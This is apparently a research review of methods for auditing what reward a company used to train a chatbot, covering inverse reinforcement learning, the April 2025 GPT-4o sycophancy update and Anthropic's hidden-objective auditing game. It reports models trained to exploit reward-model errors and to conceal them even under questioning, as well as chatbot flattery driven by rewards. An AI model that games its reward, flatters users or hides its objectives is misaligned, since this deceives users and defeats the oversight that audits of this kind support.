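Joselowitz and colleagues used 2,000 sentences from the public Jigsaw dataset, half of them toxic, and kept 500 for testing. The recovered reward classified 84% of the test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one.

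These figures measure agreement with the dataset's labels, not with the reward that trained the policy. The recovered rewards matched the labels slightly better than the original reward did, so they failed to reproduce some of its mistakes.

The researchers also knew in advance to look for toxicity, and sorted the texts accordingly. For a closed model, they recommend choosing prompts that capture the property of interest. An auditor could use the method to check whether a company rewarded non-toxic answers, but the method is unlikely to reveal a reward for something the auditor hasn't thought of.

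As a further check, Joselowitz and colleagues retrained the original models using the recovered rewards. They measured toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of text openings for a model to continue:

| Share of toxic continuations | 70M model | 410M model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training against the reward | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| After training on the original reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| After training on the recovered reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |

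The recovered reward worked about as well as the original for both models. But the result for the larger model is weak evidence, because even the original reward barely changed that model.

The method failed on a poorly trained 70M policy. The recovered reward was right only 50% of the time, no better than guessing, and retraining with that reward raised the share of toxic continuations to 16.5%. If a company's training had little effect on some behaviour, an auditor has little evidence from which to infer the reward for that behaviour.

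The software produced a new version of the recovered reward after each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of these versions classified text about equally well, but some gave large bonuses to non-toxic text while others gave large penalties to toxic text. Part of this difference may be harmless, since scores of 10 and 0 have the same gap as scores of 0 and −10. Joselowitz and colleagues consider the variety a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits a task, but an auditor can't choose this way when trying to establish what a company actually rewarded.

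The same group later tried to reduce the ambiguity. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) concentrate on the pairs that the recovered reward puts in the wrong order or scores almost equally. They report that retraining works better with the resulting rewards than with those from standard inverse reinforcement learning.

### Telling the policy's answers from the baseline's

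Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, recover a reward without sorting the answers by quality first. For each prompt, they collect one answer from the policy and four from the baseline. A neural network scores all five and learns to give the policy's answer the highest score. The probability it assigns to answer i is

exp(R(x, yᵢ)) / Σ exp(R(x, yⱼ))

where R is the network's score and the sum covers all five answers.

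The earlier example shows why this recovers the reward. Suppose the network is given answers A and B and has to predict which one came from the policy. With the original baseline, the probability that the policy wrote A and the baseline wrote B is 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12. The probability of the reverse is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. The odds are therefore 6 to 1 that the policy wrote A, and the logarithm of 6, about 1.79, equals the difference between the two log-ratios. A network that predicts as well as possible has learned the reward divided by β, up to a constant for each prompt, without being given any log-probabilities.

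To test the method, Beigi and colleagues trained policies from Llama-2-7B against five open reward models. They then used a network of 98 million parameters to estimate each reward from 50,000 pairs of answers, and compared the estimate with the real reward. In the introduction they give a correlation of at least 0.89 in every case, but in their detailed results the rank correlations run from 0.81 to 0.89 and the ordinary correlations from 0.86 to 0.91.

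The recovered rewards agreed with the real ones on 84% to 88% of preference pairs. Sun and colleagues' better copy of UniRRM reached a similar 84% after being trained on UniRRM's own scores. The two studies used different reward models and pairs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that samples from both the policy and its true baseline can be nearly as informative as a few hundred scores.

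Beigi and colleagues also trained new policies from the baseline on the recovered rewards. GPT-4 compared their answers with the original policies' and preferred the new ones 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would indicate equal quality. The baseline averaged 2.15 on the true reward, the new policy 4.41 and the original policy 4.55, so training on the recovered reward produced about 94% of the original policy's gain over the baseline.

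The new policy is less impressive when measured by its divergence from the original policy, which was 0.024. The untrained baseline's divergence from the original was 0.046, so by this measure the new policy had covered about half the distance. Two policies can earn similar rewards and still write noticeably different answers.

Accuracy depended heavily on the amount of data. In a test with one reward model, the rank correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 pairs to 0.89 with 50,000, and another 50,000 pairs did not improve it. An auditor could collect that much text from a public chatbot, if the terms of use allow it, but an equally large sample from the baseline is harder to get.

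The recovered reward is a neural network, so Beigi and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to split its score into features that people can interpret. They then look for features that add unusually large amounts to the scores of answers known to exploit flaws in the reward. In a test with a reward that favoured long answers, they found 22 such features in four groups: elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. The search needs 100 to 500 examples of the bad behaviour, so, like the maximum-margin method, it works best for problems the auditor already suspects.

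### A range of possible rewards

Both methods produce a single reward, with no indication of how different it could have been. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) use Bayesian statistics to estimate a range. They again score each text as a weighted sum of features from a language model. They start by assuming that every weight is probably near zero. They then treat the policy's answer in each pair as preferred to the baseline's, and update the range for each weight using the Bradley–Terry formula. For a single pair, this is the same calculation as in *IR³* with one baseline answer instead of four.

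Bou and colleagues tested the method on six models with 70 million to about 1 billion parameters. As in their group's earlier work, a toxicity classifier provided the true reward. They divided the pairs into five rounds and used each round's result as the starting point for the next. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the range narrowed and the predictions improved with every round.

A policy trained on the average inferred reward after the first round learned to avoid toxic words by drifting off topic, repeating itself and breaking off abruptly. Training on rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward, and the text stayed fluent. An auditor who had only a single estimate from the first round, rather than a range, would have had no warning that it was unreliable.

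The method also measures uncertainty for each text. Bou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.989 between this uncertainty and how far a text's features lie from those of the training data. Much of this correlation follows from the form of the model, because uncertainty about the weights in a weighted sum has a larger effect when the features are extreme. The measure can still help auditors recognise prompts on which they shouldn't trust the recovered reward.

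But the reported range can be too narrow. To keep the calculation manageable, Bou and colleagues treat the uncertainty about each weight as independent of the others. Suppose the policy's answers are always longer and more flattering than the baseline's, to the same degree. A weight of 0.8 on length alone would fit the data, and so would 0.8 on flattery alone, or 0.4 on each. An exact calculation would give a wide range for both weights, but the approximation would give a far too narrow range around 0.4 for each. The range also includes only rewards that are weighted sums of the chosen features, so more data can't show that the true reward has a different form.

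### Comparing any two models

An auditor who can read both models' probabilities can also use the log-ratio to find words that one model favours more than the other does. Christian and colleagues (2026) do this, building on their observation that for almost any two language models, there is a reward that would turn one into the other.

Simply ranking words by log-ratio gives poor results, because a vocabulary contains many tokens that neither model would ever use as an answer. If one model gives a fragment of code a probability of one in a trillion and the other gives it one in a billion, the log-ratio is 6.9. That is far higher than answer A's 1.10, although no user will see the difference. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

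½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is the token's probability under the first model and q is its probability under the second. The result, called the mixture-weighted log-ratio, is 0.44 for answer A, −0.10 for answer B and almost exactly zero for the code fragment.

The researchers tested the measure by training a copy of Gemma 2 2B to answer questions about the greatest thing ever with ten words linked to authority, including "obedience" and "hierarchy". They compared the copy with the original on nine questions left out of training. When the prompts used the training format, the weighted score ranked all ten words in its top ten, but the plain log-ratio did not.

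The weighting makes the reward harder to infer. If an answer's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, its log-ratio is 2.30, about twice answer A's, but its weighted score is only 0.001. The measure is therefore good at finding changes that many users would notice, but it tends to miss rare behaviour that the company rewarded strongly.

Christian and colleagues also compared three Gemma 2 models with seven Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters. In all 21 comparisons, the implicit reward for turning Gemma into Llama scored "Freedom" higher than "Love". But nobody trained any of these Llama models from Gemma, so no such reward existed. An auditor who picks the wrong baseline will still get plausible scores, and nothing in the calculation will show that they are unrelated to what the company rewarded.

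### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

Even with the right baseline and unlimited data, different rewards can explain the same behaviour, a problem called non-identifiability. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, Rafailov and colleagues prove that the unknown constant for each prompt has no effect on the ideal policy.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which other changes to a reward leave behaviour the same. It covers agents that take a series of actions, each of which leads to a new state and earns a reward. For a chatbot, an action can be writing one token, and the state is the conversation so far.

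An agent that always takes the best action reveals only which action is best. If the rewards for three answers changed from 3, 2 and 1 to 30, 2 and 1, it would still give the first answer. An agent that takes better actions more often, but not always, also reveals how much better those actions are. The drift penalty makes a policy behave this way, so the log-ratio contains information about the size of a reward. An auditor who knows β can use this information to judge the reward's strength, which is hard to do when β is unknown.

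Skalse and colleagues show that two ambiguities remain for agents of this more variable kind. One is when the agent receives its reward. A company could award a point at the end of a good answer, or award it as soon as the opening sentence makes a good ending likely and take it back if the answer goes wrong. Such adjustments, known as potential shaping, don't change the agent's behaviour. If early and late rewards count equally, they cancel out over a complete answer, apart from a constant that depends on the prompt. An auditor can therefore compare the rewards for whole answers, but can't tell from behaviour which words earned them.

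The other ambiguity arises when an action has an uncertain result, such as when a chatbot can't be sure how the user will reply. Suppose flattery pleases half of all users and annoys the other half. A reward of 1 in both cases has the same average as a reward of 3 when the user is pleased and −1 when the user is annoyed, so both lead to the same behaviour. If the chatbot moves to a service where only 10% of users like flattery, the averages become 1 and −0.6, so the first reward still favours flattery while the second now discourages it.

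Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When the probabilities of outcomes differ between two environments, a reward inferred in one may give almost no information about the other. This affects long conversations and agents that use websites or software, because the responses of users, websites and software vary. Single answers are unaffected, because once the model picks a token, the resulting text is certain. Observing behaviour in several environments can reduce the ambiguity, but only if the agent has learned to do well in each. An outside auditor can't retrain a company's chatbot for a different set of users.

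These results also assume that the auditor knows how the reward led to the behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption for human preferences, which are hard to infer because people often act against their own interests. The paper describes behaviour as the result of a reward and a planner, which is whatever process turns the reward into actions. It shows that for any behaviour and any reward, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward.

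Several explanations could fit a chatbot that flatters its users. The company may have rewarded flattery. It may instead have penalised flattery but made a sign error that trained the chatbot to seek low scores. Or the reward may have had no effect, because the chatbot already flattered people before training began.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not identify the reward. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds very little to the description, so a reward and its exact opposite are about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that anyone inferring human preferences has to add assumptions about what counts as rational, and that these assumptions can't come from observation.

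Auditors of chatbots are in a better position, because the planner here is a training procedure that engineers designed and recorded. Auditors can reasonably assume that the company trained its model towards high scores, which rules out the sign error. A much more realistic possibility is that the chatbot was already flattering before this training, and auditors need the baseline to rule that out.

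### Substitutes for a missing baseline

Auditors who don't have the baseline must compare the policy with something else. Rafailov and colleagues faced a similar problem when they trained on public preference pairs without the model that wrote the answers. They made a stand-in by training a language model on the preferred answers. This gave their training a suitable starting point, but an auditor of a closed chatbot has no record of the preferred answers and can't do the same. Training a stand-in on the chatbot's own answers would be worse, because it would produce a copy of the policy and all the log-ratios would be close to zero.

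An earlier public version of the same chatbot is a more promising substitute. Suppose a company trained two versions from the same baseline, with rewards r₁ and r₂ and penalties β₁ and β₂. The log-ratio between them is then

log(π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)) = r₂(x, y)/β₂ − r₁(x, y)/β₁ + a constant for the prompt

Comparing two versions of a model shows only what changed between them. If both were trained with a bonus of 0.2 for flattery and a β of 0.1, each favours a flattering answer about 7.4 times as strongly as the baseline did, but comparing them would not reveal the bonus. If the company kept the bonus but halved β for the newer version, that version would look as though it had gained a reward for flattery.

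The comparison is therefore best suited to questions about updates. Someone who had saved enough answers from GPT-4o before and after the April 2025 update could have used the method in *IR³* to look for differences between them, and flattery should have stood out. But companies withdraw old versions, so auditors need to collect answers while a version is available. Two versions may also differ in their pretraining data or fine-tuning, and the method would attribute the effects of those differences to the reward as well.

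An open model from another developer is the least suitable substitute, because differences between model families, such as the one between "Freedom" and "Love", would appear in the inferred reward as if the company had rewarded them.

### From small test models to commercial chatbots

The evidence for these methods comes from conditions that are much simpler than a commercial training process:

| Study | Policies tested | Known reward | What the auditor needs |
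|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | 70M and 410M parameters | A toxicity classifier | Texts from both models, sorted by toxicity |
| Beigi and colleagues | Mainly 7B | Five open reward models | About 50,000 pairs of answers from both models |
| Bou and colleagues | 70M to about 1B | Mainly a toxicity classifier | Pairs of answers from both models |
| Christian and colleagues | 2B, with ten planted words | None, as the training used example answers | Probabilities from both models |

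The first three groups trained the policies themselves, starting from a baseline they had access to, and could compare their results with the true reward. Bou and colleagues worked with continuations of about 20 tokens, while a chatbot's answer may be hundreds of tokens long.

Companies usually train a chatbot in several stages, each with its own reward. If every stage starts from the previous stage's policy and reaches its own ideal policy, the log-ratio between the final policy and the original baseline is the sum of r/β over all the stages, plus a constant. An auditor can see only this total, not what each stage contributed. Suppose a safety stage lowers the reward for confident medical advice by 0.3 and a later helpfulness stage raises it by 0.3, both with a β of 0.1. The two effects cancel, and the auditor would conclude that the company had never rewarded or penalised such advice.

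Fine-tuning on example answers adds further differences, as with the two released versions of Nemotron 3 Nano, and the inferred reward would include these too.

Many chatbots now write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and users can't read it. If the reward depends only on the final answer, an auditor can still apply *IR³* to the visible answers, because adding up the ideal policy's probabilities over all possible reasoning gives the same formula for the answer alone. The formula no longer holds exactly when the company also rewards qualities of the reasoning, as Nvidia did with its bonus for brevity. With such a bonus, an answer that the model usually reaches after little reasoning appears to have a higher reward than the company gave to the answer itself.

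## What a chatbot's behaviour reveals about its reward

Most public claims about what a company rewarded are made without such a calculation. Somebody notices that a chatbot flatters people or avoids a topic, and concludes that the company rewarded it for doing so. But the model may instead have picked up the habit from its pretraining text or from example answers it learned to imitate. The habit may also come from the system prompt, the instructions that the company adds to every conversation. Or the company may have rewarded something else that tends to go with the habit.

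### When a habit does point to the reward

The inference is safest when an auditor has the baseline and knows that only training against the reward separates it from the policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such training makes a habit more common. To see what happens to flattery, take the factor exp(reward/β) from the ideal policy's formula and average it over the flattering answers and over all the others, counting each answer as often as the baseline writes it. Then

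odds of flattery in the policy = odds in the baseline × (average factor for flattering answers ÷ average factor for the others)

Flattery becomes more common exactly when its average factor is larger.

Suppose 20% of the baseline's answers to a prompt are flattering, flattering answers all score 0.2 more than the others, and β is 0.1. The odds of flattery rise by a factor of 7.4, so 65% of the policy's answers are flattering. If only 1% of the baseline's answers had been flattering, the same reward would have raised that to 7%. An auditor therefore learns little about the reward from the size of the increase without knowing the baseline rate.

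Even a large increase in flattery doesn't show that flattering answers usually score higher, because a few very high scores can dominate the average factor. Suppose nine in ten flattering answers score 0 and the tenth scores 0.5, while every candid answer scores 0.1. Candid answers then score twice as high on average, but flattery still rises from 20% to 59% when β is 0.1. It falls slightly when β is 1.

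If flattering answers also tend to be more confident, a reward for confidence will make flattery more common, so the increase also does not show that the reward responds to flattery itself. Shapira and colleagues note that earlier evidence linking RLHF to flattery is mostly observational and often does not establish whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or both caused the increase. In their own experiments, agreement often received a higher reward, and the difference in reward predicted which way behaviour moved.

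### Habits that come from earlier training

Researchers disagree about when in training sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, first appears. Some have found it in models that have only been pretrained, while others found almost none there and attributed it to later training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from base models to finished releases. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and recorded the probability the model gave each option.

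Their method measures how strongly a model favours its own answer separately from how much a user's suggestion shifts it. Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 70% and answer B 20%, a lead of 1.25 in log-odds. A suggestion that shifts the log-odds by 1.5 towards B puts B ahead. After further training, the model gives its own answer 90% and B 4%, a lead of 3.1, so the same shift no longer changes the answer. An auditor who counted only changed answers would wrongly conclude that training had made the model less responsive to the user's opinion.

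Sycophancy turned out to be at least two behaviours with different origins. Every base model already shifted towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers, but every version with further training abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did.

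Two of those versions, from the OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 families, had been trained only on example answers, before any preference training. Examples alone can therefore teach a model to back down, a habit many people attribute to the reward. Some of the examples may have come from chatbots trained with RLHF, so another model's reward could still be the indirect cause.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

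OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, and users soon posted examples of its extravagant praise. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes one in which ChatGPT called a plan to sell excrement as a gag gift "genius". Such posts showed that the chatbot flattered people, but they couldn't show why, or how often, since users tend to share the most striking answers.

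The first popular explanation was the system prompt. OpenAI changed it late on Sunday, and an employee, Aidan McLaughlin, wrote that the system message used at launch had unintended effects. A user known for extracting hidden prompts had obtained both versions, and Willison compared them. The old version included an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", while the new one included an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

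Willison later added that OpenAI had confirmed the phrase wasn't the cause, and that other observers said it had been in the prompt for much longer. The explanation had been convincing because the wording seemed to invite flattery and an insider had blamed the prompt. The new prompt was a stopgap while OpenAI restored the earlier model, and an instruction that suppresses a habit shows only that the model follows the instruction.

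OpenAI changed the prompt on Sunday night and began to restore the old model on Monday, so outside testers could have measured the effect of each change by putting the same questions to ChatGPT before the prompt change, between the two changes and after the restoration. If most of the flattery had survived the new prompt but disappeared once the old model was back, the model update would have been the main cause. But the tests could not have shown which part of the update was responsible.

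One outsider, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, came closer by drawing on experience. He told Goldman (2025) of *Fortune* that such problems are a side effect of how companies train models to be helpful and controllable. He also warned that a model told not to flatter may learn to avoid only the flattery that people would notice. Adler pointed to training a day before OpenAI's detailed account, but his argument was too general to identify a particular reward signal.

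That information came only from OpenAI, in two stages. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It listed thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the signals it used, but didn't mention that the update had added a reward based on them. OpenAI disclosed that reward in a longer account on 2 May, where it wrote that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

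The attribution is also uncertain in the longer account, where OpenAI named changes to memory and the use of fresher data as other possible contributors. OpenAI had seen memory make flattery worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. It did not report retraining the model with one change removed at a time. It later found, with ARGO, that a reward model trained on ordinary users' preferences was mildly sycophantic. That finding makes the thumbs signal a more plausible cause, but it concerns a different reward model.

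OpenAI itself missed the problem before release, despite having all the reward signals. Its automated tests looked good, and most users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured flattery. Adler makes the same criticism in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*. A test for flattery needs only the chatbot's answers, so an outsider could have run one too.

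### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's investigation into goblin mentions, published in April 2026, is the best-documented later case of a company tracing a model's odd habit to a reward. It began after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI traced a larger rise after GPT-5.4 to the "Nerdy" personality.

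An outsider could have found that link by switching the personality on and off and counting words. The shares OpenAI published imply that the average Nerdy answer contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average answer without the personality. OpenAI argues that a general internet fashion would have spread more evenly. But an outsider could not have told from this test whether the reward or the system prompt caused the difference, because the Nerdy personality had its own prompt, which asked for playful language and told the model to enjoy the strangeness of the world. OpenAI thinks that prompt partly explains the quirkiness.

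To separate the prompt's effect from the reward's, OpenAI compared training scores for answers with and without creature words, and the Nerdy signal stood out. Outsiders don't have these scores. An auditor with query access would make a similar comparison using matched pairs, which are designed to differ in only one respect. OpenAI's answers were not designed that way, so other playful features could have contributed to the scores.

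The habit also spread from one model to the next. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward that favoured goblins, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. It launched without the personality but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins among its example answers, and describes a loop in which one model's answers become examples for later training. Anyone studying GPT-5.5 alone could not have told whether its goblins came from a current reward or from examples shaped by an older one.

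By then OpenAI had added an instruction against mentioning goblins to Codex, its coding tool, where outsiders could read it. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the academic Ethan Mollick, who inferred that the model would otherwise mention goblins a lot. He was right, but outsiders couldn't tell from the instruction what caused the habit.

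### Anthropic's auditing game

In 2025 Anthropic set up a test in which the organisers knew the cause of a model's habits and the auditors didn't. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate and underrating answers that recommend seeing a doctor.

They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents that presented these errors as real, many of them citing a fictional Oxford study. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors, first with example answers and then with a simulated reward model that made those errors. They also trained it to hide what it was doing.

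The finished model also exploited the other five errors, which its training had never rewarded. For example, it ended poems with verses about the poem itself. An auditor who inferred from such a poem that the reward favoured these endings would have been wrong, because the model had learned a more general habit of doing whatever the documents described as scoring highly with reward models.

To confirm this, Marks and colleagues gave the model news articles about new biases, such as a fondness for blocks of code. The model adopted a bias more often when the article attributed it to reward models than when the article attributed it to other groups, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. This kind of control matters because, as OpenAI explains, a model that changes its style after learning what a grader rewards may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users want the same thing.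 OpenAI therefore tests cases where the grader's preference conflicts with that of the user or the developer.

Four teams then had to explain the odd poems and list related behaviours. To succeed, a team had to trace the poems to the reward-model errors and identify more than 90% of those errors. The table shows how many hours a team took to discover the model's knowledge of the errors.

| Team | Access | Result | Hours elapsed while working | Total researcher-hours |
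|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Succeeded | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Succeeded | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Succeeded | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Queries only | Failed | Over 14 | Over 70 |

All three winning teams succeeded by finding the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the texts in their sample of pretraining data. On Team 1, a single researcher did this by giving the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and using a sparse autoencoder to see which internal features became active. One was a feature for reward-model biases, and the texts that activated it most included the invented documents. Team 2 catalogued strange answers, found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject, and used it to find the same documents.

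Team 3 wrote the start of the model's answer, phrased as the model's private notes on what it should "remember not to mention". After sampling hundreds of continuations, the team noticed references to reward models and an Oxford study. It was about to search the data for those terms when it found the documents through a chance match on an invented person's name.

Team 4, a group of researchers from outside Anthropic, identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found the cause. It noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10, but could not rule out that Anthropic had trained each behaviour directly. The training data would have helped the team rule this out, because it contained no examples of some of the behaviours.

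Team 3 had the weights but only queried the model, so its main advantage over Team 4 was the data. Marks and colleagues believe queries alone could have been enough, because the model lists all 52 errors when asked about the Oxford study by name. However, Team 4 never learned that the study existed.

The game had only four teams, of different sizes and backgrounds, so it can't reliably rank the methods. The documents also made the game easier than a real audit. A shorter post, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, cautions that auditors can't expect a small part of the data to explain everything that is wrong with a real model.

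### The open replication

Anthropic's model was not public, so other researchers could not practise on it. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a similar model from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data. They used the same invented documents but replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation. This model also exploited errors that its preference training had left out.

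The researchers then had Claude devise conversations to make the model admit what it was doing, and trained the model to resist them. The model had often confessed before this training, but afterwards it almost never did, even when Claude knew what it was hiding or could write the start of its answer.

Asking the model to write the user's next message also failed, as did asking it to continue a description of an assistant that behaves strangely. These indirect methods had revealed information about the errors in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively, from Anthropic's original model, but almost never did so with the new one. A more promising clue came from a sparse autoencoder trained on the ordinary Llama model. One of its features became active where the new model exploited an error, whether by recommending a film or by adding needless decimal places. But the feature also responded to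 chemistry and other technical text, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not run a game with human auditors, so nobody knows whether it would have led a team to the answer.

Querying a model works better when the task is only to find a habit. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent investigate them. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent found the behaviour about 37% of the time. The best methods, in which another model generated a wide variety of prompts for the agent, succeeded more than half the time and outperformed tools that examine a model's internal activity. The agent could submit up to ten guesses per model, and only one had to be right.

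The audit easily found flattery that appeared in nearly every answer, but often missed behaviours that depended on context, such as praising only people who worked at Anthropic. The researchers had instilled all of these behaviours with example conversations or invented documents, not with a reward, so an auditor who correctly reported flattery but blamed a reward would have been wrong about the cause every time.

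### Measuring trade-offs between values

Instead of looking for a single habit, an auditor can measure how a chatbot balances values that conflict, such as honesty and kindness. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, borrow a model that psychologists developed to explain polite speech. A typical question describes somebody who baked a cake and a speaker who privately gives it one star out of five. The chatbot chooses what the speaker would say from eight options, four descriptive words and their negations. The model assumes that

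probability of a remark ∝ exp(α × [w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × appearance])

Information measures how well the listener can work out the real rating, and kindness is the rating the listener infers on average. Appearance measures how well the remark conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. The number α sets how consistently the speaker picks the best remark.

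This invented example, which leaves out appearance, shows how the weights affect the speaker's choice. Suppose a listener who hears "terrible" has a 70% chance of guessing one star and guesses 1.4 stars on average, while a listener who hears "not amazing" has a 20% chance of guessing one star and guesses 2.6 on average. Information is the natural logarithm of the chance, which is −0.36 for "terrible" and −1.61 for "not amazing". With α at 4 and weights of 0.6 on information and 0.4 on kindness, the speaker chooses "terrible" 75% of the time. With the weights reversed, the speaker chooses "not amazing" 71% of the time. Murthy and colleagues work backwards, estimating the weights from the chatbot's choices.

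They applied this to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. When they told the models to make somebody feel good rather than be informative, the weight on information fell and the weight on appearance rose, a pattern they had predicted for sycophancy. The instructions shifted the models' weights much further than similar instructions shift people's. The weights therefore reflect both the model and its prompt, so an auditor who found this pattern in a chatbot with a hidden system prompt could not attribute it to the reward.

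Murthy and colleagues could say more about causes in open models because they controlled the training. They trained eight versions, one for each combination of two starting models (Qwen and Llama), two preference datasets and two training algorithms. Versions trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset designed to favour truthfulness and following instructions, generally put more weight on information than those trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF. When the starting model and algorithm are the same, such a difference can be attributed to the preference data.

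The starting model appeared to matter more than the dataset or the algorithm. Qwen stayed more informative than Llama throughout, even when both were trained on the same preferences. Their developers had already fine-tuned both models, so this difference may come from earlier rewards as well as from pretraining. If an auditor finds that two companies' chatbots differ in honesty, the difference could easily come from their starting models.

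### Comparing a chatbot with its peers

Some comparisons can make the reward a less likely explanation for a chatbot's behaviour. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2026) describes a way to find topics on which one provider's chatbot departs from its peers. The auditor sends the same questions to all the models and turns each answer into an embedding that reflects the topic. A model's deviation is the average distance between its answers and the others'. For a second measure, the auditor has a language model score each answer for qualities such as evasiveness, then compares the target's score with the median for its peers. Neither measure requires agreement on what a neutral answer would be.

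They tested eight models and services on 100 questions about topics sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1 deviated strongly on DeepSeek's own service, but not when hosted by Amazon. Neither version stood out on 100 questions about topics sensitive in the United States. Meta's chatbot deviated on questions about Meta, while the open version of Llama 4, the model behind it, did not.

If a chatbot behaves differently on its provider's service than on another host running the same weights, the reward can't explain the difference, because its effects on the weights would appear in both places. More likely causes are a system prompt, a filter or another part of the provider's service. But outsiders can't confirm that the weights are the same, and the provider may have trained its version further without changing the name.

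The interface an auditor uses to test a chatbot can also affect the result. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, some through ChatGPT's ordinary interface and some through the programming interface that researchers normally use. Behaviour differed considerably between the two interfaces, so findings from one may not apply to the other.

The comparison with peers depends on which peers the auditor picks. Arbabi and Kerschbaum took most of theirs from Western companies, and acknowledge that a different selection could change the results. A habit that all the companies reward would not stand out. The method is also meant to confirm a suspicion about a particular topic, not to find topics the auditor doesn't already suspect.

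Even when a deviation appears in the weights, its cause remains uncertain. To check that their measures respond to gradual changes, Arbabi and Kerschbaum trained Llama 3.1 8B on mixtures of answers from DeepSeek's service and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The trained model deviated more on the China questions as DeepSeek's share increased, and the effect was detectable after one pass through the data. The model had learned DeepSeek's evasiveness entirely from examples, without any reward for it.

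## How far a surrogate can be trusted

If a surrogate gives flattering answers higher scores, an auditor would like to conclude that the closed reward model does too. The company can reply that the flaw is in the copy. Who is right depends on how far the two models agree, and they can agree in three ways:

- **Same choices.** The surrogate prefers the same answer as the original in each pair.
- **Same reasons.** The same parts of an answer raise or lower both models' scores.
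- **Same trained behaviour.** A policy trained on the surrogate ends up behaving like one trained on the original.

Agreement of one kind doesn't guarantee the others. Suppose two scorers prefer the answer that gives the correct dose of a drug. One responds to the dose and the other to length, but they agree on the test because its correct answers happen to be longer. They will disagree when the longer answer gives the wrong dose.

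Matching behaviour can also hide a difference, as it did with the agent that ran to the right. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent whose reward ranks the best of three options first but puts the other two in the wrong order. The agent still picks the best option whenever it is available, so the mistake goes unnoticed until that option is gone.

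Most fidelity figures for copied scorers measure only choices, including the 84% agreement between UniRRM and JudgeStealer's better copy of it.

### Same answers, different reasons

Chlenski and colleagues measured agreement on both choices and reasons for eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main test used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that each come with a short passage. For 3,270 questions, they recorded each model's log-odds of "True" against "False". Then they deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how far the log-odds moved. A large shift means the model relied on that sentence.

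Agreement between models was measured by r², the square of the correlation, which is 1 if one model's numbers predict the other's perfectly along a straight line and 0 if they don't help at all. The median r² across pairs of models was 0.72 for their predictions, but only 0.45 for the effects of deleting a sentence and 0.17 for the effects of deleting a single word. Random noise doesn't explain the low agreement on sentence deletions, because repeated measurements agreed with each other at 0.91 or better.

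An auditor would use an open model to study a closed one. For such pairs, the medians were slightly lower, at 0.67 for predictions and 0.40 for sentence effects, and the lowest values were 0.10 and 0.03.

The gap between the two medians partly reflects the fact that most of the models know the right answers. They tend to give high log-odds when the answer is "True" and low ones when it is "False", and this alone produces a strong correlation. Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison within each group:

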